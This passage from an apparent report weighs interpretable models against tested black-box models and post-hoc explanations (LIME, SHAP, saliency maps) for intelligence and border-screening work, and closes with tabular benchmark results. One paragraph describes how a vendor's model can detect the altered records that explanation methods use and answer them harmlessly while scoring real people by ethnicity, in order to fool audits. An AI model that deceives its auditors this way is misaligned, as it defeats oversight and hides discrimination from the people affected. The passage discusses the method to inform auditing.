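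Koike's alternative, the bivariate additive model (BAM), requires every term to be one smooth hill or valley on a map of two inputs. For passengers on the *Titanic*, three terms gave a readable account: a hill of higher survival for women in first class, a valley for older passengers in third class, and a smaller hill for women travelling without a spouse or siblings. This simplicity reduced accuracy on other data. With 15 terms, BAM's typical error in predicting bicycle rentals was about a third higher than that of an EBM with pairs, though well below that of an EBM without them. Koike compared pictures to argue that BAM is easier to understand, but no practitioners tested it.

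*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) replaces the curves with yes-or-no flags for classification. Each numerical column gets at most one flag for unusually low values and one for unusually high values, and the model adds up the weights of the flags that apply. FlagGAM ranked cases slightly worse than an EBM without pairs on all six complete datasets. When the researchers deleted half the entries in the test data, FlagGAM's AUC fell by 0.039 on average, compared with 0.052 for the EBM.

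The second result looks useful for agencies, whose files are often incomplete, but Zhao and Welsch deleted entries at random. A missing entry triggers no flag by default, so an applicant who hid a foreign account would get a lower score. FlagGAM can add a flag for missing data if the gaps predict the outcome, but it needs enough past examples to learn that relationship.

### Misleading weights and missing causes

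Even a very simple rule can mislead a reader if its inputs are correlated. Suppose that in an agency's records, nearly everyone who travels to a certain country also telephones it, and almost no one else does. The following three rules would fit the data almost equally well.

| Rule | Points for travel | Points for calls | Total for both | Total for calls alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
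| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

An analyst who saw only rule C might conclude that telephone calls are reassuring, and one who saw only rule A that they are irrelevant. The records give little support to either conclusion, because they contain few people who travel without calling or call without travelling, and the three rules disagree only about those people. A collection of rules like FasterRisk's can reveal this problem by showing that the points for calls change from one good rule to the next. Additive models have the same problem when their curves overlap, and Koike leaves it to future work in the case of BAM.

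A readable model doesn't show causes either. Angelino and colleagues warn that CORELS's rule lists are unsuitable for making policy, because they only predict and ignore how serious different errors are. Zhao and Welsch similarly advise against treating FlagGAM's thresholds as causal. Suppose a government sends extra guards to the embassies it thinks terrorists are most likely to attack. A scoring rule trained on the records might add two points for extra guards and forecast attacks accurately. An official who withdrew an embassy's extra guards would lower its score but make an attack easier.

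## The case for black boxes that are tested rather than understood

An analyst who can read every line of a model may still not know whether its predictions are right. The direct way to find out is to compare them with what happened. Some statisticians and philosophers think a good record on such comparisons justifies relying on a model, even if no one understands how it works.

### Breiman's criterion

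*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) divides statisticians into two cultures. Those in the first assume an equation for how the data arose, fit it and draw conclusions from its weights. Those in the second treat that process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well on cases held back from training. Breiman put 98 per cent in the first. He had joined the second while consulting on problems such as classifying ships from radar returns and submarines from sonar.

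Breiman thought statisticians in the first culture trusted their equations too readily. An equation's weights describe nature only if the equation imitates it well. In one study of university salaries, the weight for gender was statistically significant, and people took this as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether the data could answer the question. When Breiman simulated data with seven inputs, standard checks did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved.

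Breiman also saw the Rashomon effect as a reason to distrust the explanation drawn from any single model, whereas Rudin sees it as offering a choice of good models. By removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data, Breiman could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same error rate.

His preferred black box was the random forest, which builds perhaps 100 decision trees, with some randomness in how each one splits the data, and combines their predictions by vote. He compared forests with single trees on ten datasets, including these five.

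| Data | Single tree, % wrong | Forest, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Satellite data | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Types of glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |

Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the result.

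The diabetes figures fit Rudin's argument that noise narrows the gap between models, but the glass figures don't, since both methods made many errors and the forest's error rate was still eight points lower. The single trees also came from the greedy software that Rudin considers a weak baseline. The table is good evidence that forests beat the single trees available in 2001, but weaker evidence that they beat every interpretable model.

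Breiman applied his criterion to his own work too. In the 1970s he helped build a model to predict Los Angeles ozone levels 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables. His team fitted it to five years of data and tested it on the next two. It gave too many false alarms, and he called the project a failure. The test results were reason enough for the city not to use the model, whether or not anyone understood its equations.

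### Drugs, instruments and experts

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023), a critical survey of such arguments, quotes two of his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although why it works remains uncertain. Clinical trials justify these prescriptions, and a convincing theory is a poor substitute for trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that they were wrong.

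Buijsman objects that explaining a drug is different from explaining a decision. A doctor who can't say how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it to a particular patient, but a model that recommends a diagnosis takes over the part of the work for which doctors do give reasons. The objection is strongest when an agency lets a model decide. It is weaker when an analyst cites a model's score, along with its error rate, as one piece of evidence, which is closer to a doctor citing a trial.

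A trial also has to test a model for its intended use. One neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have endangered them. London recommends validating a model for one specific use and forbidding others. But a test on held-back records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, since those asthmatics had also received intensive care. To find it, someone had to notice the role of asthma or run a trial of the new use.

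In a 2020 argument that Buijsman also discusses, Maya Krishnan considers each purpose of interpretability and looks for another way to serve it. To justify belief in a model's outputs, she appeals to reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say how the process works. To find discrimination, an agency can compare outcomes between groups and inspect the training data. To combine a score with other evidence, analysts need to know which indicators the model tracks, which they can learn by experiment. In the earlier example of an informant who had only noticed that a traveller paid in cash, an analyst could change the payment entry, rerun the black box and see how much the score changed.

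Buijsman doubts that these substitutes cover everything. A model with a good overall record can be wrong about unusual cases. Software can flag those cases, but it can't show the analyst whether the model handled them sensibly. If an analyst and a model use the same indicators and disagree, a list of the indicators doesn't show which of them weighed the evidence better.

### What trust requires

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People already trust devices without knowing how they work. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines, and heart patients who at first check their pulse by hand gradually learn to trust their pacemakers. Interpretability isn't sufficient either, because a person could understand all three items of a rule for scoring travellers without knowing how often it will be right about next year's travellers.

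Shen's alternative starts with a "trust contract", which states the task, the kind of data and the standard for success. An agency might require a model to find at least 85 per cent of the vehicles in clear daytime images of desert airfields, with no more than one false count in 20. If the agency has plenty of such images, it can estimate directly whether the model meets the standard. Otherwise it has to infer this from other evidence, such as performance on similar tasks.

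The contract does not cover snow, so meeting it does not justify using the model in the Arctic. An average score can also hide poor performance in snow. A model that finds 95 per cent of vehicles in desert images and 45 per cent in snow will find 90 per cent overall if nine-tenths of the test vehicles are in the desert.

Shen does consider the ability to run the model at will necessary. This rules out some black boxes, because an agency that receives only a vendor's scores and an advertised accuracy figure can't check the model on cases of its own choosing. The case for testing therefore doesn't support the secrecy that defeated Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner whose COMPAS form contained a mistake.

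### Which decisions need reasons

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, regardless of who or what makes it. In one of his examples, a bank's fraud detector locks a credit card until the customer confirms the purchase. Since the customer makes the final decision, the bank needs only an accurate detector. In another, software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins thinks it would be wrong to keep such a tool out of use because its decisions can't be explained.

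He argues that this tool can't cause harm, because if it misses a cardiac arrest, the operator is no worse off than before. He concedes in a footnote that operators might stop listening for what the software doesn't flag. A false alarm could also send an ambulance to the wrong patient. Border agencies face the same difficulty on a larger scale. A flag that only prompts a second check poses little risk to each traveller, but it may affect 100,000 of them.

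Robbins supports black boxes only for decisions that need no explanation. When a decision requires one, such as refusing a loan, he would exclude machine learning altogether. He argues that to judge whether a model's reasons are acceptable, people must already know which considerations are acceptable, and could therefore write them into an ordinary program instead. Buijsman replies that people can recognise good driving without being able to write down the rules for it. Scoring rules suggest another reply, since officials can agree that an undeclared foreign account is a fair consideration and still need data to decide whether it deserves one point or three.

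On Robbins's view, an agency could use a black box to count vehicles or to choose which files an analyst opens first, but not to put someone on a watch list. He gives watch-listing as an example of a decision that people shouldn't face without an explanation.

### The cost of a missed attack

Intelligence officials can argue that because people may die if an agency misses an attack, anyone who gives up accuracy for readability has to say what the readability is worth. In the earlier example of 10 million people with 100 real threats, if a black box detects 90 threats and a scoring rule detects 85 with equally many false alarms, choosing the scoring rule leaves five more threats undetected. Greater accuracy can also protect innocent people. If both models detect 90 threats but the black box wrongly flags 0.9 per cent of everyone else instead of 1 per cent, about 10,000 fewer people face a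 check.

Robbins worries that a blanket demand for explanations would also push designers back to hand-coded programs, which can handle only the situations their designers thought of. An agency that accepted only patterns its staff could put into words might miss a smuggling method that nobody had yet described.

Rudin's rule conflicts with this argument only when a thorough search fails to find an interpretable model as accurate as the black box. Even then, analysts who can read the interpretable model's scoring rule might correct some of its mistakes, so the fairest test would compare how many threats analysts miss when they work with each model.

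Military institutions have been reluctant to rely on test results alone. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both ask that military AI be explainable. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, gives a reason largely unrelated to accuracy. Commanders must justify their decisions to subordinates, peers and the public, and may be unable to do so if they can't account for a system's conclusion. A test record wouldn't explain why the system picked out a particular building.

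### When a test record is good evidence

Breiman acknowledged that the theory behind his approach makes one assumption, that all the data come independently from the same unchanging source. In practice, an agency needs confirmed outcomes, test cases that resemble future ones, reasonably stable conditions and a way to notice when they change. Counting vehicles in satellite images comes much closer to meeting these requirements than warning of coups does.

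| Requirement | Counting vehicles | Warning of a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Representative cases | Analysts can sample recent images from every region and season | Most past coups happened under different governments and in different decades |
| Confirmed outcomes | Analysts can count by eye, though decoys and camouflage may fool them too | There are few coups, and one that a warning helped to avert looks like a false alarm |
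| Stable conditions | Terrain and equipment vary, but analysts can label new images | The causes may change before enough new cases occur |
| Monitoring | A weekly recount can reveal a decline | A decline may stay hidden for years |

Suppose analysts label 10,000 vehicles and the model finds 9,000 of them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 89.4 to 90.6 per cent, compared with 68 to 99 per cent for the earlier model that detected 18 of 20 cases. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because vehicles in one image share light and weather. If analysts then check 500 vehicles a week and the detection rate falls to 80 per cent, they will find about 100 misses a week instead of the usual 50.

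Suppose a model gives each of 20 countries a 10 per cent risk of a coup in the coming year. If it is calibrated, about two coups should follow. But if the real risk is 20 per cent in each country, and coups are independent, there is still about a one in five chance of two or fewer. A model that understated the risk by half could therefore look accurate, or even too pessimistic.

### Making up for missing cases

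Agencies can create some of the cases they lack. A border agency could send 200 of its own staff through an airport with hidden packages and realistic bookings. If the model flagged 180 of them, its detection rate for such travellers would probably be between 85 and 94 per cent, a much narrower range than 20 real cases allow. But the test would cover only the smuggling methods the agency thought of, and real smugglers may use others. The military can likewise park vehicles under camouflage and photograph them from above, but an agency can't stage coups to test a model that predicts them.

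Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model fail, is possible for both tasks. A team could invent records for a fictional country, change them so that its soldiers are no longer paid, and see whether the predicted risk of a coup falls. If it does, the team has found a likely fault without waiting for a coup. However, the team chooses its examples because they are difficult, so its success rate doesn't show how often the model will fail in ordinary use. A team that finds no faults may also have missed some.

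The best substitute for a record on coups is probably a record on related events. An agency could use its model to forecast hundreds of cabinet resignations, mass protests and disputed elections each year, and check whether events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. A bad record would be a good reason to distrust the model's coup warnings, but a good record would be weaker evidence for trusting them, because coup plotters hide their plans, while protest organisers advertise theirs.

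Shen accepts that people must rely on this kind of indirect evidence when they can't test a model on the task itself, and that interpretability can then help them learn more from less data. If an analyst can see that a coup warning depends mainly on unpaid wages in the army, she can ask a source in the capital whether the soldiers have been paid.

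## How post-hoc explanations work and how faithful they are

A black-box model that warns of a coup doesn't show what the warning depends on. A post-hoc explanation might show an analyst that it depends on unpaid wages, so she would know to ask her source about them.

### The case for adding explanations

DARPA launched its Explainable AI programme in May 2017, and intelligence analysts were among its intended users. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes an analyst who receives recommendations from a system that searches huge collections of images, video and text. Many of the recommendations are false alarms, and the analyst must decide which to report as evidence. Gunning and Aha believed that the most accurate methods were often the hardest to explain, so they wanted techniques that would make models easier to understand without losing much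 accuracy. DARPA funded 11 teams to develop these techniques, and some worked on interpretable models or on neural networks that learn more meaningful features, so the programme did not depend on post-hoc methods alone.

Nuclear proliferation researchers make a related argument based on the scarcity of data. In *Explainable AI* (2021), from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the lab's Mark Greaves contrasts his work with Amazon's. Amazon has vast amounts of data and loses little if it recommends the wrong lawn mower. A model that estimates whether a country has a nuclear weapon learns from very few examples, and a mistake could be disastrous. Greaves therefore wants such a system at least to explain its conclusions, so that experts can check them and make up for the gaps in its training.

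This only works if the explanations are faithful. If an explanation names the wrong measurement, a physicist may correct a mistake that the model never made. DARPA planned to judge explanations mainly by their effects on users, including satisfaction, trust and task performance. An unfaithful explanation could satisfy users, but it would probably do less to help them predict what the system would do next, which DARPA also planned to measure.

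### LIME

Suppose a border agency's black box gives the following risks, depending on how a traveller pays and what ticket he buys.

| | Return ticket | One-way ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Pays by card | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Pays in cash | 0.30 | 0.80 |

A traveller pays cash for a one-way ticket and receives 0.80. The analyst sees only that number and wants to know what produced it.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) answers by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour around this one traveller. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps:

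1. Make thousands of altered copies of the case, each with some of its features removed or changed.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a short linear formula to the weighted outputs, and present its weights as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

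where f is the black box, z is an altered copy, π(z) is its closeness to the original and Ω penalises long formulas.

The result depends on how quickly LIME reduces the weight of cases as they get further from the one being explained. If it weighted all four cells of the table equally, the coefficients would be 0.40 for cash and 0.30 for the one-way ticket. If it ignored the traveller who differs in both respects, they would be 0.60 and 0.50. The second formula matches the three nearest cells exactly, but it predicts a risk of −0.30 for someone who pays by card for a return ticket. A LIME explanation can therefore be accurate near one case and absurd further away.

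Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models whose reasoning they already knew. They trained decision trees and linear models that used at most ten words to classify any product review, then checked how many of those words LIME found. On average, it found more than 90 per cent. This is good evidence that LIME can identify the inputs a simple model uses, but people need it for complicated models. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a black box is highly non-linear even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the linear explanation fits and showing that figure to the user.

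### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the columns as the contributors and the model's output as the proceeds. The method adds the columns one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order. The contribution of column *i* is

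φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the full set of columns, and v(S) is the model's output when only the columns in S are present. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out column *i*. The fraction is the share of orderings of the columns in which exactly the columns in S come before *i*.

For the border model, let "absent" mean paying by card or holding a return ticket. There are only two orders.

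| Order | Cash adds | One-way ticket adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cash first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Ticket first | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The contributions add up to 0.70, the difference between 0.10 and 0.80. Lundberg and Lee require this property and two others. An absent input must contribute nothing, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much in every combination. They show that only Shapley's formula meets all three requirements.

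But these figures don't show the most important part of this model, which is the interaction between cash and a one-way ticket. Cash alone raises the risk by 0.20, and a one-way ticket alone raises it by 0.10. The other 0.40, more than half the total, is added only when a traveller has both, and SHAP divides it equally between the two columns. An additive model with a term for the pair would show the interaction separately, as some extensions of SHAP do, but the standard list of SHAP contributions does not.

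Suppose a second model has no such combination and gives 0.10 with neither feature, 0.50 with cash alone, 0.40 with a one-way ticket alone and 0.80 with both. Its SHAP values are also 0.40 for cash and 0.30 for the ticket, so the analyst would see the same explanation. If the analyst discovers that the traveller had a return ticket, the risk score should fall to 0.50 under the second model but to 0.30 under the first. An analyst who subtracted the ticket's 0.30 from 0.80 would get 0.50, which is wrong for the first model.

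### Exact values and correct accounts

Calculating SHAP values exactly can take a lot of computation, because 20 columns have more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, estimates the values from a sample of subsets. For models made of decision trees, including random forests, the TreeSHAP algorithm can calculate the values exactly in a reasonable time. This removes sampling error, as defenders of post-hoc explanations point out, but it would not change the 0.40 and 0.30 above, which are already exact.

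It also doesn't specify what "absent" means. Most models can't run with a column missing, so the software has to fill in values, usually in one of two ways. Suppose a model gives everyone who pays in cash a risk of 0.80 and everyone else 0.10, and ignores the ticket type. In past records, half the travellers paid in cash, and they were exactly the ones with one-way tickets, so the average risk is 0.45.

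One version of SHAP averages the model's output over people who share the known entries. Everyone with a one-way ticket paid in cash, so knowing only that the ticket is one-way raises the expected output to 0.80. Cash and the ticket each receive 0.175, even though the model doesn't use the ticket. Another version fills the missing column at random, as if the columns were independent, and gives cash the full 0.35 and the ticket nothing.

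Both calculations are exact. The second gives a better account of this model, but it runs the black box on people who don't exist, such as cash buyers with return tickets. That is harmless here because this model doesn't use the ticket. A model that did might give erratic outputs for such people, because its training data included none, and those outputs would affect the explanation of a real traveller.

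Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the first way and offered the assumption of independence as an approximation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of several versions of SHAP for high-stakes uses, notes that faithfulness varies significantly with how each version treats absent inputs. An agency that reports a SHAP value should therefore say which version it used.

### Saliency maps

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that seem to affect a classifier's output most. The simplest kind displays the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM applies a similar calculation to a late layer of the network and highlights broader regions. Guided backpropagation also uses the gradient but discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which makes the picture sharper.

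A sharp outline around a missile launcher looks like evidence that the network recognised the launcher. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of whether it is:

- **Random weights.** They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and drew the map again each time. A faithful map should change, because the network has lost what it learned.
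- **Random labels.** They shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. That network can't classify new images better than chance, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed the first because its maps did not change even after every layer was randomised. On the second, its maps changed somewhat but still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the image changes from a blank baseline to the full picture, gave a mixed result. Its maps lost the correct pattern of positive and negative values almost at once, but a person could still make out the shape of a bird after the researchers randomised many layers.

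Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. An edge detector would also outline the launcher. The tests can expose bad methods but can't show that a method is faithful, because a map that changes when the weights change may still highlight the wrong pixels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly defends guided backpropagation. When an image contains one prominent object, trained and untrained networks may both respond mainly to that object. The researchers instead put two objects in each image and trained networks on labels that depended on only one of them. Both ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object. The original failure may therefore be partly due to the choice of images. An agency could run a similar check by training a network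 on composites of trucks and buildings in which only the trucks determine the label, then checking whether the maps highlight only the trucks.

### Models built to mislead, and methods that disagree

A dishonest vendor could pass an audit by designing a model to deceive the explanation method. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) recounts how Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 by making LIME and SHAP produce arbitrary explanations. Both methods rely on a model's outputs for altered records, which often look unlike real ones. A model can detect the odd records and score them by a harmless formula while scoring real people by their ethnicity, so that the explanation describes the harmless formula. This is a serious problem for an agency that audits a vendor's secret model, but it doesn't show that SHAP misdescribes a model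 nobody has rigged.

Methods also disagree when nobody is trying to deceive, which Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" in 2022. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023) compared nine methods on finding anomalies in system logs, predicting malware and detecting manipulated images. The methods differed widely in which inputs they rated as important, and none was best at everything. Methods that trace the output back through the network, such as Integrated Gradients, were better than LIME and SHAP at identifying the relevant inputs. But the explanations from Integrated Gradients failed to distinguish normal from manipulated images, while those from the plain gradient succeeded.

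Explanations that disagree can all be correct. LIME's weights of 0.60 and 0.50 for the border model are the amounts by which the risk would fall if the traveller changed only his payment or only his ticket. SHAP's 0.40 and 0.30 divide the total rise in risk between the two. Both sets of weights are correct, but they measure different things. The danger is that an analyst who sees only "importance: 0.40" will make her own assumption about what it measures.

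### What an analyst can infer from SHAP

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied two questions that people often try to answer with SHAP: whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output responds to that input at all.

SHAP can fail to show how a model's output responds to small changes in an input, even when the model has only one input. In that case, the input's SHAP value is the output for one person minus the average output for everyone. Suppose a model predicts a traveller's risk from their number of earlier trips. If the risk is 0.30 for a traveller with ten trips and the average is also 0.30, the SHAP value is zero, whether the risk is rising steeply, falling steeply or flat at ten trips. Changing the model's output for people with 50 trips would also change the average, and therefore this traveller's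 SHAP value, even if the outputs for people with about ten trips stayed the same.

The theorem generalises this. It covers any method whose contributions add up to the difference from a baseline and which, when a model is a sum of separate curves, treats each curve on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. For any two ways that a model might behave near a person, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model that behaves in each way and give both models the same SHAP value. It follows that

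specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a test that uses only SHAP values is guaranteed to identify 70 per cent of the models that respond to an input, it can't be guaranteed to correctly rule out more than 30 per cent of those that don't. Guessing without the SHAP values could do as well.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can take more than a few values, which excludes yes-or-no columns, and to flexible classes of models such as neural networks. For a linear model, SHAP does give the right direction. The theorem's guarantee also concerns the worst case, and real networks might be better behaved than the ones in the proof.

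Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and found the right answers by changing one input in small steps and rerunning the network each time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

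Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly, which is how they got the right answers. This takes little computation for one column but much more when many inputs change together. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect from a group of ten pixels more than 90 per cent of the time, provided the output doesn't change too abruptly. An agency needs access to the model to do this, which is another reason not to accept a vendor's scores alone.

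### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have not overturned these results. They have measured how faithful the methods are in particular settings, and the methods usually do better than chance but are well short of completely faithful.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) explained many models of similar accuracy and scored the explanations with a rank correlation. Random explanations score about 0, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

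| Data | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Wine quality | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The 11 chemical measurements in the wine data correlate with one another, which makes it harder to attribute the output to any one of them. Columns in intelligence files often correlate too, so the wine scores may be the better guide to them.

SHAP also seems better at identifying which features matter than at identifying the direction of their effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with SHAP's ratings. The ratings had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, but no correlation distinguishable from chance with their direction. In the linear version of the experiment, the classifier's own weights predicted direction much better, with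 a correlation of 0.41. This fits what Bilodeau and colleagues found with quite different models.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a more favourable result, based on 100 cases and a small language model. LIME and two versions of SHAP identified influential words better than random choice or deleting one word at a time. On one task, deleting the words that one version of SHAP rated highest lowered the probability of the model's answer by about 0.66. However, LIME and SHAP choose words by measuring how the model's output changes when groups of words are removed, so a test that deletes groups of words is close to what they were designed to do well on.

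*VARSHAP* (2025), which proposes a more local alternative to SHAP, notes that there is no ground truth to compare attributions with. Researchers instead combine several measures, such as whether the highlighted inputs affect the output and whether small changes to a case leave its explanation roughly the same. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* recommends calculating both on the same data and model. An agency could require these scores before adopting a method, but an average score wouldn't identify the travellers whose explanations are wrong.

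Another problem, raised by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) in *The Attribution Impossibility*, is that explanations can change when an agency retrains its model. If two columns are closely correlated, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and the next run a model that relies mainly on the second. No single ranking of all the columns can describe both models correctly. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets surveyed. It is a preprint by independent researchers, and the percentage needs confirmation, but the basic argument follows from the Rashomon effect.

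SHAP may describe each model correctly, so the instability is not an error in SHAP. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when two columns are interchangeable. This is a sensible way to summarise what the data support, but the average may not describe the one model that flagged a traveller.

### Explanations as leads for debugging

Engineers can use even an incomplete explanation to find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether posts in online discussion groups were about atheism or Christianity. It classified 94 per cent of held-back posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The researchers then compared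 this classifier with one trained after they had removed many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Correct on held-back posts | Correct on separate websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Misleading words removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on the held-back posts would have chosen the worse classifier, which is a problem for the view that testing is enough. Supporters of that view can reply that the posts were a bad test, and that a better test, on the websites, revealed the fault without any explanation. But an agency doesn't always have a second source of labelled cases, or know that it needs one.

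Ribeiro and colleagues also built a deliberately bad classifier that labelled any animal in front of snow as a wolf. LIME highlighted the snow, and the number of machine-learning students who named it as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25 out of 27. Snow is easy to see and name, so the result may not hold for subtler faults.

An engineer who gets a false lead while debugging loses only some time, because she will test it before changing the model. An official who receives the same explanation as the reason for searching a traveller may never test it. Analysts could reduce this risk by treating explanations as leads to test too. SHAP would point an analyst to the cash payment and the one-way ticket, and four runs of the black box would then show that the combination matters most. With ten yes-or-no columns, she would need 1,024 runs to see every combination. A computer could finish those quickly,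 but she would then have to read a table of 1,024 risks.

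## Whether interpretable models lose accuracy on tabular data

An analyst with an interpretable model does not need post-hoc explanations, so it matters how much accuracy an agency loses by using such a model. Public benchmarks that now compare dozens of methods on the same tables show a real loss, which looks large or small depending on the measure. Rudin called the loss a myth for tabular data in 2018, before the best of today's black boxes existed.

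### The TabArena benchmark

For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51. They removed duplicates, images stored as tables, and tables not collected for a real prediction task. Of the remaining datasets, 38 are for classification, such as predicting yes or no, and 13 are for regression, which means predicting a quantity such as a price. The public leaderboard opened in June 2025 with 16 methods.

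The benchmark trains each method on two-thirds of a dataset, tests it on the rest, and repeats this up to 30 times with different splits. Most methods run with their default settings and with 200 random alternatives. A "tuned" entry uses the settings that did best in validation, and a "tuned and ensembled" entry is a weighted average of models with different settings. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), the best-known additive model, used a range of settings chosen by its inventors, so a careless set-up probably doesn't explain its results.

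The leaderboard ranks methods by Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. If one method's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of wins against the other is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A second measure, improvability, is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the given method's, averaged over the datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, the error is 1 minus the AUC.

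*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries. The team built one of the competing models, but this doesn't affect the rows below. CatBoost is a black box made of boosted trees. Kumo-Tabular and TabPFN-3.5 are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained on a huge number of other tables before being used on the one at hand. The last column converts improvability into AUC for an imaginary dataset on which the best method reaches 0.90.

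| Method | Elo | Improvability | AUC if the best is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1957 | 4.4% | 0.895 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1859 | 7.6% | 0.892 |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1400 | 16.7% | 0.880 |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1254 | 20.6% | 0.874 |
| Random forest, tuned and ensembled | 1173 | 22.7% | 0.871 |
| Linear models, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 33.8% | 0.849 |

CatBoost is rated 146 points above the EBM, so it should win about 70 per cent of their comparisons. Kumo-Tabular is rated 703 points above the EBM and should win about 98 per cent. The ratings don't measure the size of the wins, because a method that always won by 0.001 would have the same rating as one that always won by 0.1.

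The margins are modest. In the imaginary dataset, the best method's error is 0.10. If that is 20.6 per cent lower than the EBM's error, the EBM's error is 0.10 / 0.794, or 0.126, and its AUC is 0.874. Given 1,000 pairs of people, each with one real threat and one harmless person, the EBM would rank 874 pairs correctly, CatBoost 880 and the best method 900. But AUC doesn't measure where in the ranking the extra mistakes fall. An agency that can open only a thousand files cares about the top of the list, and methods with similar AUCs could differ more there.

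An average over 51 datasets may also overstate how much accuracy interpretable models lose on noisy problems. In the earlier noise example, the better model's error was a third lower before chance reversed some of the outcomes, but only about 10 per cent lower afterwards. Whether someone will smuggle or a government will fall probably depends on chance at least as much as the typical benchmark outcome does.

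### Where the loss is largest

The EBM does worse against CatBoost in regression, where its rating is 371 points lower and it should win only about 11 per cent of comparisons. In classification the gap is 98 points, and the EBM should win about 36 per cent. The intelligence tasks discussed so far, such as flagging travellers and warning of coups, are classification tasks, so the smaller gap is more relevant.

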